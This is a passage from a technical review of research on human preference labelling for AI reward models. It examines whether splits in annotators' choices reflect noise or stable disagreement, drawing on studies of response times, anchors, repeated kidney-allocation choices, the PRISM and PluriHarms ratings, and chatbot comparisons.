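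People can differ a lot in how sharply they choose. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. As the drift-diffusion model implies, average response time was longer when the bars were equally close (2.2 seconds) than when the difference was largest (1.4 seconds). But the effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold between participants. Some of that variation may come from eyesight or effort rather than caution.

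Reading time is another difficulty, because two long chatbot answers may take minutes to read and only seconds to decide between. Echenique and colleagues show how to remove a constant reading time, but leave for future work the case where it varies randomly or between people. They suggest treating answer length as an extra feature to account for the difficulty of comparing long answers.

Their test with real people used choices that take little reading. In data from an earlier experiment, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money immediately and $10 after a delay of one day to one year. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to money and delay, then averaged these estimates to get a target. They tried to recover the target's direction (the relative weight of money and delay) from random samples of choices that didn't identify who made each one. With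 5,000 choices, the similarity to the target (1 is a perfect match) was 0.998 when they also used response times. It levelled off at 0.993–0.994 when they used choices alone.

Both methods were therefore close, and the target came from each person's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The test supports using response times to correct for differences between people, but it does not independently confirm that faster answers mean stronger preferences. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so nobody can yet run the same test on them.

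### Choosing among three responses

Asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses can reveal opposing tastes that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose one response is long, one medium and one short. Half of people gain 2 units of utility from each step up in length, and the other half lose 2. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose from all three, about 44% pick the long response, 44% the short one and only 12% the medium one. Indifferent people would pick each a third of the time.

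Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that such choices can determine the whole distribution of tastes. Each person needs to make only one choice, and does not have to rank the other two responses. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people and the following conditions:

- A response's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary from person to person.
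- Given these weights, people choose by the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three or more options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The features can vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- People's tastes do not affect which responses they see.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet with text. Some features, such as whether a response contains a refusal, do not vary continuously, and nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. People may also judge responses differently when they compare three instead of two, for example by choosing the middle one as a compromise.

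Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated user. Using three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained on the true personalities reached 71–77%, so using three options achieved only part of the theoretical advantage.

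The theorem also does not show that tastes last, because changing moods can produce the same choices.

### One person's labels on different pairs

Datasets that record who gave each label contain evidence about differences between people even if nobody labels the same pair twice. Suppose each person labels two pairs, each with a long answer A and a short answer B, and both pairs split 60–40. If people do not differ, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them will choose A on both. If 40% do, the extra 4 points are the covariance between people's choice probabilities on the two pairs:

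P(A on both) − P(A on pair 1) × P(A on pair 2) = Cov(p_i1, p_i2).

This holds if the random errors on the two pairs are independent. A covariance cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two variances. So if the variance of p_i is the same for both pairs, that variance must be at least 0.04, a sixth of the 0.24 variance in the labels.

A correlation between people's choices on different pairs gives only a minimum for how much they consistently disagree, because their firm preferences on one pair can be unrelated to those on another. Whether someone wants a religious reply after a loss may have nothing to do with whether they like bullet points. Finding no correlation between those choices would not show that either split was noise. The two-label method of Shirali and colleagues also relies on tastes carrying over from one pair to another when the labels come from different pairs.

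Correlations can also come from a temporary state, as when an annotator who is tired all afternoon chooses the shorter answer on every pair. Collecting the two labels weeks apart makes this unlikely. An annotator who always clicks the left response will also produce correlations if the long answers tend to be on the left, but randomising the sides prevents this. A correlation that remains after both steps is good evidence of a lasting difference.

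A developer could in principle work out each person's tastes separately if each person labelled enough different pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for cases where a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, the pairs differ in enough independent ways, and the person's choice probability on each pair is known. There must be at least as many pairs as features. A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model may use 4,096 features, while the median person in the Community Alignment sample described earlier labelled 225 pairs.

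Assuming that annotators fall into a few shared types reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose half of annotators choose long answers 80% of the time and the other half choose short ones 80% of the time. An annotator who chooses the long answer on four pairs out of five is 64 times as likely to belong to the first type as to the second, which gives a 98.5% probability of the first type. Chidambaram and colleagues developed an algorithm that alternates between estimating these probabilities and training one language model per type.

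They tested the algorithm on 1,500 simulated users from four countries, each of whom answered 32 questions according to their country's survey results. Its average accuracy across the countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single shared model and 74.0% for models trained on the true countries. Even knowing the types perfectly would have added only about one percentage point over the shared model, so this was a weak test of whether the algorithm finds types.

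### Quality thresholds

As explained earlier, comparisons alone cannot fix the absolute spread of a response's scores. The two extra labels that Fang and colleagues add for this purpose, called anchors, record whether a response's quality passes a lower threshold c₁ and a higher threshold c₂. If a response's perceived quality has mean m and standard deviation v, the chances of passing are

q₁ = Φ((m − c₁)/v) and q₂ = Φ((m − c₂)/v).

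Writing z₁ and z₂ for Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂), the solution is

v = (c₂ − c₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = c₁ + v z₁.

For example, call a response acceptable if its quality is above 0 and good if it is above 1.

| | Rated acceptable | Rated good | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 69.1% | 59.9% | 2 | 4 |
| Response B | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 |

A would win about 60% of comparisons if the two impressions were independent. The thresholds also show that A is better on average but unacceptable about twice as often.

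The ratings do not show whether the spread is noise or disagreement. The 31% of ratings that call A unacceptable could come from the same 31% of people every time, or from everyone rejecting A on 31% of occasions. The model cannot separate these cases because it has one spread per response and no term for the person giving the rating.

The spread in ratings can also come from differences in how strictly people rate. Suppose everyone thinks A is better than B by 1 unit, but some people rate all responses generously and others rate them all harshly. The ratings of each response would vary widely, even though everyone agreed that A was better. Strictness cancels out when a judge compares the two responses, because it lowers both ratings equally.

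Fang and colleagues derived the anchors in their experiments from automatic scores rather than separate ratings by human annotators. They scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model and set the thresholds at chosen percentiles of the scores. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. But its spread depends partly on the automatic scores, so it does not directly measure how much people differ.

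### A "no preference" option

Letting annotators say that they have no preference shows how much of a split could come from forced guesses. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this also limits how much stable disagreement is possible. Let α be the share of "no preference" answers when that option is available. If these people would otherwise guess evenly, and the forced choices split 60–40, the variance of people's choice probabilities is at most

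(0.96 − α) / 4.

The limit is 0.24 if no answers are "no preference", 0.115 if half are and 0.04 if 80% are. A high share of "no preference" answers can therefore rule out two large groups with firm, opposing preferences, but a low share cannot establish that such groups exist, because people may give definite answers that they would change next time.

In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, allowing "no preference" answers identified the questions on which many people lacked a preference. On the remaining questions, separating noise from stable disagreement still required repeated labels.

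### Important differences that people overlook

All these methods start from how the responses seem to people, which may differ from how good they would seem after careful checking. Xing represents this with the formula

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × true gap.

The true gap is the difference a person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly that difference affects the choice, and the default covers other influences, such as a liking for confident language. Very different combinations produce a 60–40 split:

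| Explanation | Default | Attention | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are nearly equal | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 0 | 0.05 | 8.1 |
| B is better, but A makes a better first impression | 0.805 | 0.2 | −2 |

Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot separate the three parts. For any true gaps and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Collecting more labels, training a larger reward model, or asking the same person again does not help, because the answers depend only on the total on the right-hand side. Even when the default and attention are known, low attention makes labels much less informative. Near a 50–50 split, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to determine which response is better.

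Response times have a similar limitation. They help show how large a difference seemed, but an annotator who misses a dangerous error may take as long as one who correctly sees a tie. Xing also found that people in the tilted-bar experiment were more likely to choose the bar they had looked at longer, even when the true difference was the same. Recording gaze might help identify what people overlooked, but people may also look longer at an option because they already favour it.

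Uneven attention can also make a standard reward model rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's advantage over either. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. If the three pairs are equally common, fitting Bradley–Terry scores gives B about 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, ranking B above A.

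The same example shows how a search for hidden types can mislead. Everyone in it has the same tastes but notices some differences more easily than others. So no single set of scores reproduces all three choice rates, which could wrongly suggest that people have different tastes.

Xing looked for this kind of misfit in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of AI models. Across 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties, about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds did not fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling error (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts could also cause the misfit, so the result does not show that attention was responsible.

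Giving annotators more time or a reliable reference, as suggested earlier, is a more direct test of whether they overlooked something.

### Reasons for disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked directly for the causes of disagreement in a study first released in 2024. They used the diverging pairs described earlier, which made up 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the categories consistently.

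| Class | Cause | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits on the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
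| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or faulty content | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers' classifications agreed moderately well, with kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58. The researchers conclude from the percentages that most disagreement reflects taste rather than mistakes.

The table shows that many splits have an understandable explanation. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Someone could reasonably prefer either. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples, not by asking the annotators. They also studied only diverging pairs. Pairs on which everyone agrees may differ in length just as often, and if so, length is a weak explanation for the disagreement.

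A plausible reason does not prove a stable preference either. The same person may want the long answer about necklaces when shopping and the short one when busy. A prompt with two reasonable interpretations may divide people into lasting groups, or each person may read it differently from one week to the next. Errors can also persist, as with the mistaken painkiller dose described earlier.

How strongly people prefer a response is somewhat better evidence. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Those splits are unlikely to come from annotators being nearly indifferent, though moods and overlooked errors could still explain them.

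Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict which pairs would divide people. They measured how often a model ranked a pair that divided people as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40–49%, while the best of the models that predicted a distribution of scores reached 61.5% on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Some divisions are therefore predictable from the text, but close comparisons on which individuals waver are predictable too.

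Later researchers used the study to argue against treating all disagreement as noise. Fang and colleagues cite it as a reason to model a spread of scores. Saravanan and colleagues cite it too, but caution that even lasting disagreement does not always reflect a meaningful difference in values.

A developer can test an annotator's stated reason for a preference against their other choices. If an annotator who prefers response B "because it is shorter" also chooses shorter responses to unrelated prompts weeks later, the explanation becomes much more credible. If their later choices are unrelated to length, the reason may have applied only to that comparison or that day.

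## What repeated labels have shown

Few researchers have asked people the same preference question more than once, and most of those who did were not asking about chatbot responses. The most detailed results come from choices between kidney patients, where some people answered the same question twenty times.

### Kidney-allocation choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers designed three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide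 people. They randomly swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make repeats harder to recognise.

The two studies measured stability, the share of a person's answers to a question that match their most common answer. Stability was about 99% for the obvious questions in both studies and 86–88% for the three divisive questions in Study Two. On each of those three, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four split their own answers almost evenly. In Study One, only one question really divided people, and the 59–41 split was almost the same as in the running example.

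The published figures are enough to estimate how much of each split comes from stable disagreement. A person's stability S_i is either p_i or 1 − p_i, so p_i(1 − p_i) equals S_i(1 − S_i). Averaging over people gives

noise variance = S̄(1 − S̄) − (standard deviation of S_i)²,

where S̄ is the average stability. For the 59–41 question, this is 0.897 × 0.103 − 0.151², or about 0.070. Ten answers slightly understate how inconsistent a person is, and the usual correction (multiplying by 10/9) raises the result to 0.077. The total variance of the labels is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242, so noise accounts for 32% of it and stable disagreement for 68%.

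| Split | People | Average stability | Self-agreement | Cross-agreement | Share from stable disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59–41 (Study One) | 19 | 90% | 85% | 52% | 68% |
| 63–37 (Study Two) | 52 | 86% | 79% | 53% | 54% |
| 53–47 (Study Two) | 52 | 86% | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| 72–28 (Study Two) | 52 | 88% | 82% | 60% | 56% |

Sampling error could move the Study One share by about 17 percentage points in either direction and the Study Two shares by about 10. But noise in individual choices cannot explain the splits on its own. If everyone in Study One had chosen the more popular patient 59% of the time, average stability over ten answers would have been about 64% rather than the observed 90%.

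Average stability is also close to the highest accuracy a personalized model could reach. On the 59–41 question, a model that always predicted the more popular patient would be right 59% of the time, and one that knew each person's usual choice would be right nearly 90% of the time. (The true ceiling is slightly lower, because even someone who guesses will give one answer more often by chance.)

Most of the noise seems to come from people being nearly indifferent between the two options. If it came mostly from slips, it would also show up on the obvious questions, where people departed from their usual answer only about 1% of the time. Participants in Study Two were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. On the divisive questions, people were less stable when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally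 (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the estimated difference in value). They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11–14 seconds compared with 9–10 for the rest.

A second analysis seems to show much less stable disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, predictions matched 80% of the time between models of the same person from different sessions, and 73% of the time between models of different people. The researchers call the small difference surprising. However, they fitted each same-person model to one session and each different-person model to all of a person's sessions. Less data makes a model less accurate, which lowers the same-person figure more. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule,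 predictions from different sessions' models matched only 89% of the time.

Dropout may have made people look more consistent than they are. Study Two recruited 82 people, but the results cover only the 52 who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers. The stability measure pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so changes of mind during the two weeks count as noise.

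### Noise or a change of mind?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Six questions appeared twice in every session. The features split seven to one between the patients in the two easiest questions and four to four in the two hardest.

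People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and less often on the two easiest questions. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time. Keswani and colleagues plot how participants split on each repeated question but do not give the percentages, so the calculation used for the earlier study cannot be repeated here.

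They argue that the instability was more than random noise, because it was greater for people who found a question difficult, weighed more features or took longer. The link with difficulty does not support this, because they defined difficulty as a small estimated gap between the patients, and Thurstone's model predicts that ordinary noise will cause more switching when the gap is small. The link with the number of features is ambiguous, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will probably give some weight to features the person does not care about.

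Changes over time are better evidence that people changed their minds. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, although the rank correlation was only −0.12. The researchers also divided participants into four groups by how stable their answers and fitted models were.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
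| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each feature mattered |

The groups do not show how common instability is, because the researchers set the cutoffs at the median, which puts about half the participants on each side. The pattern in the last group also comes partly from the measure of change, which adds up the differences from one session to the next and so can only rise. Errors in the fitted models increase the total further.

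How a developer should respond to a change depends on its cause. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have got tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

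People with unstable answers and models were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because people's choices are noisy.

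For the group that was unstable on both measures, the model's error rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Pure noise would have kept the error rate constant, so at least some of these people seem to have changed how they decided within two weeks. A personalized model would need newer labels to account for such changes.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

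The kidney studies treat each answer as a sign of some underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may not reflect one. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.
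- A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic described this in 1995. A neutral answer about a controversial celebrity may seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can both produce choice noise. If someone with a non-attitude has to choose between two responses and picks at random, the label is no evidence of what they want. A label based on a constructed preference carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a person chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be reasonable. They object to treating both kinds of label the same way, and to training on answers that depend on wording or presentation order.

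### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, whose annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the items were similar but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

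Ratings can change even when preferences do not. Someone might rate A 80 and B 60 one day and A 60 and B 40 another day, but still prefer A. Ratings in PRISM are also hard to repeat exactly because its slider does not show the number. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep participants from anchoring on the number.

A bigger problem is that most of these pairs don't repeat the same question. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and only 44 of those came from the same model. PRISM participants saw several models' responses to the same prompt, so in many of the other pairs they may have liked one response more than another.

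A check in the paper's appendix, which covers far more pairs from PRISM, gives an inconsistency rate of about 55%. The rate is nearly the same for identical prompts and loosely similar ones, which one would expect if it mostly measures how much a person's ratings vary from one response to the next.

Annotators in PluriHarms never rated the same prompt twice. The 673 pairs of ratings come from 100 annotators and seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of the seven prompt pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its students. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The appendix classes those cases as consistent because the annotator noticed the difference.

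The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent requests in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Random noise does not fully explain that example. The average rating fell from 79.6 for one version of the reactor request to 64.7 for the other, so the change in wording lowered ratings overall. The averages for the other two pairs differed by at most 1.1 points. Repeating a question word for word would not reveal such an effect, because everyone would see the same wording both times.

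### The 44 exact repeats

The 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and model come closest to repeated labels. The ratings in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted it into one of four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
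| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the response | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response that agreed with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistent ratings and left out exact repeats that differed by less than 15 points. The cases are also not fully independent, because the three ratings of the greeting can form up to three pairs.

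The categories also depend on what Ghafouri and colleagues thought a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a reason to prefer one reply to another. But a participant might rate a greeting by comparing it with the other responses on the screen, or lower the rating because the conversation had gone badly. The researchers acknowledge that the categories are interpretations, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

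### Do inconsistent annotators give more permissive ratings?

In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency tends towards permissive ratings and does not simply average out.

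The limits of the scale could produce much of this correlation, because people who rate near the top have less room to vary. Suppose two annotators both make random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. One perceives a prompt's harm as 60 on average, and the other, who is stricter, perceives it as 100. Ratings can't go above 100, so the scale cuts off half of the stricter annotator's errors. If each annotator rates the prompt twice, the two ratings will differ by at least 15 points about 60% of the time for the first annotator and 31% for the stricter one, even though their errors are equally large before the cutoff.

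The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, so the direction of the correlation depends on where most ratings lie. Nine of the 14 prompts in the seven pairs had average ratings above 50, so the top of the scale matters more if the rest of the dataset is similar. The results for individual pairs fit this explanation. Two ratings were most often within 15 points of each other for the pair nearest the bottom of the scale (89% of the time, with averages of 6) and the pair nearest the top (80%, with averages of 86 and 80). For the other five pairs, it was 43% to 69%. People may also find extreme cases easier to judge, so this pattern does not prove that the scale is responsible.

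A fairer test would compare annotators with the same average rating. If the less consistent ones still judged particular prompts less harmful, the claim would be much stronger.

The 18.6% figure has a similar weakness. If inconsistent annotators also have more lenient standards, removing them leaves a stricter group, and the verdicts change because of stable disagreement. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The filter would also keep an annotator who rates everything 100 without reading. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

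### Repeated labels on texts

Researchers who study language rarely report self-agreement. *Consistency is Key* searched the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000, that did so. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Over a quarter did not give enough detail to tell how long researchers waited before repeating an item, and most of the others repeated items within a single session.

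An earlier method, disagreement deconvolution (Gordon et al., 2021), tried to account for self-disagreement when evaluating classifiers. It estimates the label each annotator would usually give once random inconsistency is removed, then tests a classifier against those labels instead of the majority vote, because a classifier can match the majority vote well and still contradict many people's settled judgements.

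*Consistency is Key* measured both kinds of agreement on the same items, so its results also give a stable share for each task.

| Task | Self-agreement | Cross-agreement | Share from stable disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
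| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 23% |

On these figures, most of the disagreement was noise, even about whether a text was offensive. Disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, which people often consider an objective question, had the largest stable share. The differences between tasks are uncertain because there were only 16 annotators. The researchers also chose texts that had divided earlier annotators, so the shares may not hold for ordinary texts.

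The divisive kidney questions had much larger stable shares, at 54–68%. This is probably because they set clear values against each other, such as years of life gained against time on the waiting list, and gave the facts as short lists. The same person may interpret a text differently on another day, which adds noise. But the studies also used different people, schedules and ways of choosing questions, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

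### Repeated labels on chatbot responses

Two studies from late 2026 include small sets of repeated judgements about pairs of chatbot responses. In one, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again in the same session, with the responses in the opposite order and at least 12 other items in between.

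| Type of similarity | Same rating on the repeat | Same person within one point | Different people within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

People therefore agreed with themselves more than with each other, which suggests lasting differences in how they judge similarity or use the scale. But 24 repeats are too few for a precise estimate, and people may have remembered a rating they had given minutes earlier. They were also told to ignore which response was better, so the results provide little evidence about how consistent their preferences would be.

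The repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did concern preferences, and they produced the 68% self-agreement mentioned earlier. The prompts were questions that participants had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response used stored information about the participant and the other did not.

When people repeated a comparison three days later, those who had called a response "slightly better" favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), and those who had called it "much better" did so in 34 of 46 (74%). With so few repeats, chance could explain the difference between the two rates. Still, people did not repeat 12 of the 46 strong preferences, so calling a response "much better" is weak evidence of a stable preference, at least for comparisons like these.

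The 68% would probably have been higher if participants had been forced to choose, because answering "about the same" on the repeat counted as failing to favour the original response. In the main data, 18% of answers were ties. If ties were equally common on the repeats and a forced choice had split them evenly, self-agreement would have been about 77%. Sampling error alone gives the 68% a margin of about plus or minus 11 percentage points.

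The study cannot show how much people disagreed with each other, because every participant judged responses to their own questions using their own information. Using a cross-agreement figure from another dataset does not solve this. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and subtracting that from 68% would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

| Type of question | Study | Self-agreement | Cross-agreement on the same items |
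|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | Boerstler and colleagues | 79–85% on divisive questions | 50–60% |
| Labels for short texts | *Consistency is Key* | 69–81% | 59–76% |
| Similarity of two chatbot responses | Qiu and colleagues | 67–79% for exact ratings | Reported only in other forms |
| Preference between two chatbot responses | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | None |

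None of these studies measured both self-agreement and cross-agreement for preferences between ordinary pairs of chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues could not determine the consistency of the TL;DR annotators for the same reason. The stable shares from other tasks range from about 15% to 68%, which is too wide to tell whether a typical 60–40 split between two chatbot responses comes mostly from noise or from stable disagreement.
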